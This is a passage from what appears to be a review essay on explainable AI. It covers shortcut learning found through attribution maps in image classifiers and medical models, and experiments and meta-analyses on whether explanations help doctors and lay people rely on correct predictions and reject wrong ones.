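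The networks from the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks dogs above cats (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common on both animals. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those trained without any watermarks. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%.

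Some of this highlighting may be accurate. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs had watermarks, so the watermark probably affected them slightly. Still, a user could not have told from one of these maps whether the network had learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier discoveries of this kind, which seems right wherever a map is the only evidence.

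It can also be hard to tell from an accurate explanation whether a model is at fault. *Auditing shortcut learning and misclassification in artificial intelligence-based breast cancer genomic subtyping* used attributions similar to SHAP to examine a model that assigns tumours to subtypes. The model relied heavily on PR and HER2, two proteins that pathologists routinely measure, and the paper describes this as shortcut learning. But both proteins are medically relevant, and a good model need not give every predictor equal weight. The paper also links this reliance to predicting two of the subtypes too often, and such errors are better evidence of a fault than the attributions are.

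### Wolves, huskies and newsgroups

The best-known demonstration of the check comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

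Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were right, but the classifier mislabeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
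|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. It is common knowledge that snow is not part of a wolf, the students had all taken a machine learning course, and the two errors already pointed to the snow. There was no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier, so we can't tell from it whether the explanations would have lowered trust in a good model as well.

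The test with newsgroup messages did include a better and a worse model, the two classifiers described earlier. The one with higher test accuracy did worse on new web pages. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion, but no expertise in machine learning, compared explanations from both classifiers side by side. Each worker saw six messages with up to six words highlighted, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. The test had four settings, combining two explanation methods with two ways of choosing messages, and 100 workers took part in each. Workers were good at picking the better classifier in every setting, and best with LIME and submodular pick.

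Other workers then improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. After three rounds, averaging 3.6 minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. They deleted 200 words on average, and 174 words were each deleted by at least half of the workers.

These are good results for the method, though the workers had an easier job than most users. They were comparing two models and knew that one was better, whereas a hospital with a single model has nothing to compare it with.

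### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues used this check to find out why their COVID-19 networks did so badly at new hospitals, and followed it up with direct tests. They computed attribution maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted places where radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19: the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, the diaphragm and the shoulders.

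They also trained a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to make X-rays from the negative collection look like those from the positive collection, and the reverse. The generator changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the image borders. Since it had learned from the two collections and not from the classifiers, its edits showed only what a classifier *could* use. The researchers therefore ran the altered images through their classifiers, and the predictions reliably changed.

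As a direct test, they swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds for the negative image by more than the marker did, and none lowered the odds for the positive image by more. In another test, they moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive collection. This multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

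Each of these tests used only one or two images, so the size of the effects may not be typical. But changing the marker changed the prediction, which largely answers the objection Clark and colleagues raise about maps.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Larger models trained on more varied data still learn shortcuts, as *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The paper also lists shortcuts that attribution maps tend to miss, including the scale of an image, its colours, and the absence of something. Recent work therefore relies more on edited images.

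*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a single finding to a real chest X-ray from a text prompt. Two radiologists reviewed 800 of the edited images and judged 93% realistic. For the six findings that the researchers kept, the editing succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers then ran edited images through four existing models that estimate the probability of several conditions at once. Adding one finding generally also raised the estimates for the others. Even in the least affected model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the estimates for other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. The models had apparently learned that patients with one condition often have others.

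Part of the increase may be correct. The edits often enlarged the heart too, in 35% to 50% of cases for most findings and 92% for fluid in the lungs, so a model would be right to raise its estimate for an enlarged heart. It is harder to see why fluid in the lungs should affect the estimate for a hernia. When the researchers trained a new model on real and edited images together, most of these effects disappeared and its accuracy generally improved. But because each edit had added only one finding, the new model learned a new shortcut and tended to underestimate a condition when another was present.

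All these checks depend on someone thinking of the right feature to change. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) reduce this dependence in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* by using a dictionary of 6,144 visual features that another network has already learned. Their method changes one feature at a time, generates the resulting picture, and ranks the features by how many of these edits reverse the classifier's decision. A person then compares the pictures before and after the edits and marks each feature as valid evidence or a shortcut.

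The method was tested on a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, built on DINOv3, a large pretrained image network. The top feature was automatically labelled "bin", but the pictures showed that it changed the body of the car, which is valid evidence. Rail tracks, with 40 confirmed reversals, and graffiti came next. Earlier research had reported the graffiti shortcut but not the tracks. Retraining raised accuracy, averaged over pictures with and without tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. The reviewer doesn't have to suspect the tracks beforehand but does have to recognise them as irrelevant when they appear. A shortcut that isn't in the dictionary would still go undetected.

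### What a sensible-looking explanation is worth

Often the check turns up nothing suspicious. How much should that reassure anyone? It depends on how often flawed models also produce sensible-looking explanations.

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models are flawed, and that 90% of the sound ones have explanations that look sensible. The table compares two possible rates of sensible-looking explanations among the flawed models.

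| | 60% of flawed models look sensible | 10% of flawed models look sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models that look sensible | 720 | 720 |
| Flawed models that look sensible | 120 | 20 |
| Chance of a flaw if the explanation looks sensible | 120/840 = 14% | 20/740 = 3% |
| Chance of a flaw if it looks odd | 80/160 = 50% | 180/260 = 69% |

Before the check, the chance of a flaw was 20%. If flawed models produce sensible-looking explanations 60% of the time, seeing one lowers that chance only to 14%, and few hospitals would change their minds about buying a model on that basis. If the rate is 10%, the chance falls to 3%, which is a good reason for trust. If the rate were 90%, the same as for sound models, the chance would stay at 20% and the check would be useless.

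In general, a sensible look multiplies the odds of a flaw by

(share of flawed models that look sensible) / (share of sound models that look sensible).

Explanations of one model by one method are not independent, so reading ten of them does not justify applying this factor ten times. At the 60% rate, doing so would lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 20% to about 0.4%. If none of the ten X-rays has a hospital tag, for example, reading all ten explanations reveals no more about whether the model relies on the tag than reading one.

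### How often flawed models pass

In the husky experiment, 3 of the 27 students (11%) still trusted the bad classifier after seeing explanations, which is close to the figure in the favourable column of the table. Other experiments suggest that this rate is much higher when users don't know what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a slight blur in the background. The researchers counted a network as flawed only if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them to the class linked to it, and as sound only if this figure was below 10%.

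When an image contained the tag, the maps for flawed networks highlighted it, but so did many of the maps for sound networks. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays, integrated gradients scored 0.67 with flawed networks and 0.46 with sound ones. For dogs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77, and the plain gradient scored higher with sound networks (0.76) than with flawed ones (0.71). None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

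Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
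| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a concept, such as "hospital tag", affects the score for a class, but the user has to supply the concept. Participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations without a warning rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, so the explanations had some use. But they still gave the flawed model a 3, the middle of the scale, which isn't a rejection. Only participants who had both a warning and the TCAV scores rejected it.

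*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some methods may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. For the check to work, the explanations of flawed and sound models must differ measurably, but people also have to notice the difference, usually when they can see only one model's explanations.

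Professionals miss a great deal as well. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Five used SHAP plots. The other six used plots from a generalised additive model, a type of model simple enough for people to inspect directly. The researchers had planted four faults in the data:

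| Planted fault | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the average age (38) replaced the real one | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education appeared as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

Participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, even though the researchers asked about each feature directly and counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success. Participants did better on two further issues, such as whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, which brought the average to 2.5 issues out of 6.

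In a survey of another 197 data scientists, the researchers rearranged the feature names in half of the explanations so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the altered explanations thought the model less reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and just as willing to deploy it. This was partly because most couldn't read the plots properly. Only 5.6% correctly described what the score axis meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels.

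These results don't directly measure the share of flawed models that pass, because that share also depends on the shortcuts, the users and the tools. But for shortcuts that nobody suspects, 60% looks more realistic than 10%.

### Experts who don't know the features

The check also fails if the user knows little about the features in the explanation. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a planned AI tool to detect cachexia early. Cachexia is a dangerous loss of muscle and fat in people with cancer. Seven of the clinicians considered an explanation essential. The interviewers then showed them a SHAP-based list for an imaginary patient, with features measured from scans, such as torso fat and the size of certain muscles and organs.

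Seven of the 13 said they were familiar with the features and five said they were partly familiar, but further questioning showed that several knew little more than the names. Ten said they could not use the list to judge whether the tool was right. The only two who said they could were nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans but don't usually treat these patients. The oncologists and palliative-care doctors who would have to act on the prediction and explain it to the patient could not use the list to check it.

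The sample was small and the tool was still under development, but the problem is likely to arise whenever a model's inputs come from one specialty and its users from another. Writing down expectations first would reveal it. A doctor who can't say whether a large pancreas should raise or lower the risk can't check the explanation, so someone else should.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Here it mostly leads people to check surprising explanations more carefully than expected ones. A doctor will investigate a heat map that highlights the hospital's tag, but will probably move on if it highlights the tumour. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls the result an "illusion of interpretability", in which maps that agree with clinical intuition hide a fragile model. *Radiomics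 and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* recommends treating a map that highlights a plausible part of a tumour as a hypothesis to test, ideally against tissue samples or gene activity in other patients.

People also explain away results that don't fit. One of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed noticed that being 38 seemed to raise income more than any other age, and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The spike at 38 was a fault the researchers had planted. A survey participant thought it reasonable for the model to predict higher incomes for widowed people, since they are more likely to inherit. People can invent a story like this for almost any feature, which is the main reason to write down expectations first. An officer who has already written "age should make little difference between 35 and 40" will find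 it harder to accept such a spike.

Adebayo and colleagues warned half of their participants about which kinds of feature should not matter, which worked much like giving them a written expectation. With SmoothGrad maps, the flawed model's median rating was 3 with or without the warning. With concept scores, the warning lowered the median from 3 to 2. This suggests that an expectation helps most when the user can test it directly, although medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure.

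Experience with machine learning seems to help too. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more of it read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* and found that novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency. But few people know both medicine and how to read a SHAP plot, so it would make sense for a doctor to write the expectations and a data scientist to run the direct tests.

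A hospital could also test its own reviewers by training several models with planted shortcuts, mixing their explanations with those of sound models, and recording what share of each kind the reviewers accept. Those two rates could replace the invented 60% and 90% in the calculation above, at least for shortcuts that resemble the planted ones.

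## Experiments on whether explanations help people rely on the right predictions

After a hospital buys a model, its doctors must still decide in each case whether to follow or overrule the diagnosis it suggests, because even a very good model is sometimes wrong. Explanations help with these decisions only if they lead doctors to follow more of the right predictions or reject more of the wrong ones.

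### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, participants look at a case, such as a photograph of a mole, and give an answer. Some then see only the model's prediction, while others also see an explanation, and all of them may change their answers. The prediction-only group is essential because comparing people who see an explained prediction with people who get no help would mostly measure the value of the prediction.

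The researchers know the correct answers, so they can split the results by whether the model was right. Two kinds of case are the most informative:

| Participant's first answer | Model's prediction | Best response | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switch | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the first answer | Over-reliance |

This gives two rates: how often participants switch when they should, and how often they keep their own answer when they should. An explanation that helps people judge predictions raises at least one rate without lowering the other, while one that only makes the model more convincing raises the first and lowers the second.

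If the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose a sonographer first estimates that a foetus is 20 weeks old, the model says 24, and the sonographer settles on 23. She has moved three of the four weeks towards the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 3/4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had adopted its answer. The weight of advice measures how much she relied on the model, but not whether that reliance was justified.

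### Why more trust is not enough

Many studies measure only how much participants say they trust the system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but extra trust is only good if the models deserve it.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports an experiment in which 15 people received loan recommendations from two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. But participants were more accepting of the worse model when they could question it. Greater trust in the worse model would raise a questionnaire average and so look like a success, though 15 people are too few to establish much.

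In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients awaiting surgery, before and after they saw a system's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation, and those who trusted the system more also accepted more of its advice. This is decent evidence that doctors prefer advice with medical reasons to advice with SHAP values alone. But the study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, which don't show whether the decisions got better.

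Even accuracy can mislead. Suppose that people choose between two answers, and that they follow right predictions 80% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. Explanations raise these figures to 90% and 60%. The table shows how many of 100 decisions are then correct:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on 80 cases | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| Model right on 60 cases | 48 + 24 = 72 | 54 + 16 = 70 |

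In each sum, the first number counts right predictions people followed, and the second counts wrong ones they rejected. People behave the same way in both rows, and they have become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Accuracy rises in the first row only because the model is usually right.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found this trade-off in an experiment with explanations that included a conversational assistant. People who trusted the system more were better at switching to correct advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice, and the two effects cancelled out. The paper concludes that over-reliance grew partly because trust and understanding increased.

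Researchers still measure trust much more often than safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies of explanations for medical images. Of these, 33 explicitly measured trust, and 24 of those reported a positive effect. Only six measured safety. Two of those found that explanations made decisions safer, and two found the opposite.

### Early experiments

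In a well-known early study, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had participants judge the sentiment of reviews or answer questions from a law-school entrance exam, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right. Participants did no better with explanations than when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence.

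In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from deliberately biased models. The clinicians diagnosed hospital patients who had acute respiratory failure, and one of the models overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Heat maps showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

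### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to decide whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without a model's help. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant.

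Participants saw the prediction with only the model's confidence, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with similar photographs that had the same label, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's decisions without the model.

| Participants also saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
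|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped participants more when the model was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations make people follow the model more without helping them spot its mistakes. Participants' average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the model alone was right on 83.3% of the photographs.

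The overall column depends on the mix of ten right predictions and two wrong ones. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. If those effects held, written explanations would lower overall accuracy for any model that was right less than about 58% of the time. Most models in use should be right more often than that. But simple accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, and patients would not.

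A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V wrote reasons to support whichever label the classifier had chosen. For instance, when the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves, which is a genuine warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues report that the texts rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay person has little chance of noticing that. Three dermatologists also rated the explanations, and participants followed correct predictions more readily with poorly rated written explanations than with poorly rated heat maps or poorly matched photographs.

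### Physicians on a harder task

The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options. Without help, the physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time on the four diseases the study focused on. The model's predictions raised this by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when physicians saw only the prediction and 17.7 when they also saw a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

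Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any type of explanation. The researchers attribute this to expertise. Xu suggests in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while people with less experience may take it as another reason to believe the prediction. That is plausible, but the physicians also had very little accuracy to lose, since someone who would have got a case wrong anyway loses no accuracy by following a wrong prediction.

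Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task's difficulty. They counted participants as deferential if they were right only on cases where the model was right. More students than physicians were deferential, which supports the explanation based on expertise. But the measure is imperfect, because students can count as deferential even when their wrong answers differ from the model's.

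Written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without the model. Doctors who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test.

Half of the participants saw the model's answer before giving their own. Among physicians with written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher in this half. Among lay people it was 8.4 points higher on average, which was not statistically significant. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, so the case for asking doctors to answer first depends on how they behave when the model is wrong.

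*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 with the main numbers unchanged. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the lay results for written explanations as a gain of 13.4% and a loss of 21.1%, compared with a loss of 14.6% with the prediction alone. It gives the physicians' gains as 17.7% and 25.8%. Clinicians' average performance was best with only a prediction, but the study can't rule out that explanations made no difference to them. Some coverage overstated this result, including Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, which says without that caveat that clinicians performed best with only a prediction.

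### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

A 2026 experiment with radiologists seems to contradict these results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. The advice was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation.

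The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to catch the model's errors. Their own breakdown gives only partial support. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, or the first one on its list:

| Advice | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
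| Five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning was much better than the list at preventing over-reliance, but no better than giving almost no explanation. Part of its advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step explanations. These explanations still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, so the explanations themselves may help somewhat.

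The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors routinely list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, and one might expect a list from the model to have the same effect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering any others.

Other recent experiments also find little improvement in people's ability to catch errors:

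- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which would take someone from 70% to 73% accuracy. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.
- A small study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), recorded people's answers after they saw the prediction and again after they saw the explanation. When the model was wrong, accuracy was 33.67% both times. When it was right, accuracy slipped from 64.81% to 62.04%.
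- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) counted how many participants were more accurate than the model. With the prediction alone, 24 of 80 were. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with two kinds that varied how persuasive the text was.

### The same explanations affect people differently

An average effect near zero can mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help some people and harm others. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) examined this with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, who estimated the age of foetuses from ultrasound images of the head. Each participant judged 65 images unaided, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation highlighted parts of the image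 and showed similar parts of images from the training data.

The model's estimates reduced the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it further to 14.3, but this change was not significant. With explanations, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days.

Reliance varied just as much. One participant's estimates agreed with the model's 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% after, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Participants' comments help explain this variation. Some said the explanations showed them where to look. One found that the highlighted areas were often unrelated to the test image, and another lost all interest in the model's estimates.

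Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, counting an estimate as appropriate if the participant relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were, or did not rely on it when it was less accurate. The share of appropriate estimates rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but the increase was not significant. Trust did not change significantly either, though participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates.

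Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, though with only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a useful predictor. Most participants who called the explanations helpful afterwards had improved, but a hospital can't use that to decide in advance who should see explanations. Everyone went through the stages in the same order and nobody repeated the second stage, so some of the individual changes may be due to practice or ordinary day-to-day variation. Even so, a hospital that tests explanations on its staff should look at each person's results as well as the average.

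### Interval counterfactuals

The experiments so far mostly used attributions, similar cases or written reasons. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation. A point counterfactual names one changed input, such as savings of $5,000. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature within which the new output holds, much like the conditions on an explanation card.

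The 236 participants estimated house prices. They saw a model's predictions with no explanation, with importance scores for the features, or with one of the two kinds of counterfactual. The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants saw the features of a house, the model's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price. Those with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than those with no explanation. The other two groups did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation.
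2. Participants saw only the features, and had to guess both the true price and the model's prediction. No explanation made a significant difference.
3. Participants chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. Those with interval counterfactuals chose the model more often than those with no explanation, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

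Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so their description of interval counterfactuals as clearly superior is too strong. One type beat the control group and the others narrowly missed doing so, which is weak evidence that it is better than the others.

They also treat the smaller errors in the first part as a sign of better understanding. But the model's prediction was on the screen, so participants could have reduced their errors just by staying closer to it. The second part was a more direct test of understanding, and the explanations made no difference there. In the third part, choosing the model counts as trust. Participants generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the model, so relying on it more was sensible. The experiment doesn't show whether they chose it on the right houses.

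### What the meta-analyses find

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the meta-analysis that addresses this question most directly. It combines experiments from 27 articles on classification tasks to estimate an average effect, measured in standard deviations of participants' performance.

| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Explained predictions against no help | 0.52 |
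| Explained predictions against predictions alone | 0.09 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.15) |

An effect of 0.09 is tiny. If performance follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. With an effect of 0.52, the figure would be 64%. So nearly all the benefit of an explained prediction comes from the prediction.

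The average effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag suspects the true effect is even smaller than the pooled figure, which seems right.

Haag found average effects on accuracy of 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect of attributions was significantly different from zero, but the differences between the three were not significant, and the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21. These results are therefore not good evidence that only attributions work. Results also varied considerably between experiments, so explanations may be useful in some settings even though the average effect is small. Because Haag measured accuracy over all cases, the results can't show whether explanations increased over-reliance on wrong predictions.

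### When explanations help

Explanations are more likely to help when they contain information that the user lacks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments with this in mind. In one, people had to spot deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged the sentiment of a text, and explanations added almost nothing to what they already knew. People can already tell that "dreadful" is a negative word, but most don't know which words are common in fake hotel reviews. In the data that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews without help were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

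Explaining predictions in terms that experts already work with also seems to help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas while a device tracked their eye movements. Explanations in dermatologists' own terms raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, by 2.8 points over the same kind of help without explanations. Dermatologists can check such an explanation by looking for the named feature on the mole. The eye-tracking data suggest that the participants did some checking, since they looked harder at the images when they disagreed with the system.

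The gain is modest, at less than half an image per dermatologist. In an earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence. But *Beyond AI advice* reports that in the group's earlier data, expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. Combining judgements that people and the model had made independently raised accuracy by 3 points. Across four datasets, this method beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. The exceptions came from the hotel reviews, where people had little to contribute on their own.

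Explanations might also help by making answers quicker to verify. Suppose someone uses a language model to find the notice period in a long contract. The model is wrong 10% of the time and a mistake would cost $200, so checking the answer is worth up to $20. If reading the whole contract would take $50 worth of the person's time, it makes sense to accept the answer unchecked. If the explanation points to the relevant clause and reading it takes $2 worth of time, it makes sense to check. The explanation then reduces over-reliance by making checking worthwhile, even if the person trusts the model as much as before.

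Most attributions don't let people check whether a prediction is right. A loan officer who learns that income contributed −12 and savings −20 still has to find out whether the applicant would repay. A counterfactual explanation is easy to check by running the model again, but that confirms only what the model would do, not whether its decision is right. A heat map over a tumour may save a radiologist some searching, but she still has to interpret what she sees there.

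People might also learn when to believe an explanation if they find out which predictions were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this in 74 experiments from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Participants saw the correct answers as they went along in only ten of these experiments. The outcome was synergy, or how much better people and the model did together than the better of the two did alone.

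When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. A plausible explanation is that people who never learn which predictions were wrong can't discover which explanations go with mistakes.

The evidence for it is still limited. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also warn that slow or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, but a loan officer may wait years to see whether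 a borrower defaults and never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

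## Explanations for people affected by automated decisions

A loan officer or doctor who works with a model can usually see many explanations, change a feature and rerun the model, and sometimes find out later which outputs were wrong. An applicant who is refused a loan sees only one decision and cannot query the model. The applicant's only explanation comes from the bank, which chose the explanation method, the reference input and, if it sends a counterfactual, which of the many possible counterfactuals to send.

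*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the relationship between the bank and an applicant who disputes its decision as adversarial. A provider such as the bank can have a reason to hide a mistake, because it may lose trust or become liable if it admits one. The applicant's one advantage is knowing facts about their own life that the bank does not.

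### Understanding, recourse and contesting

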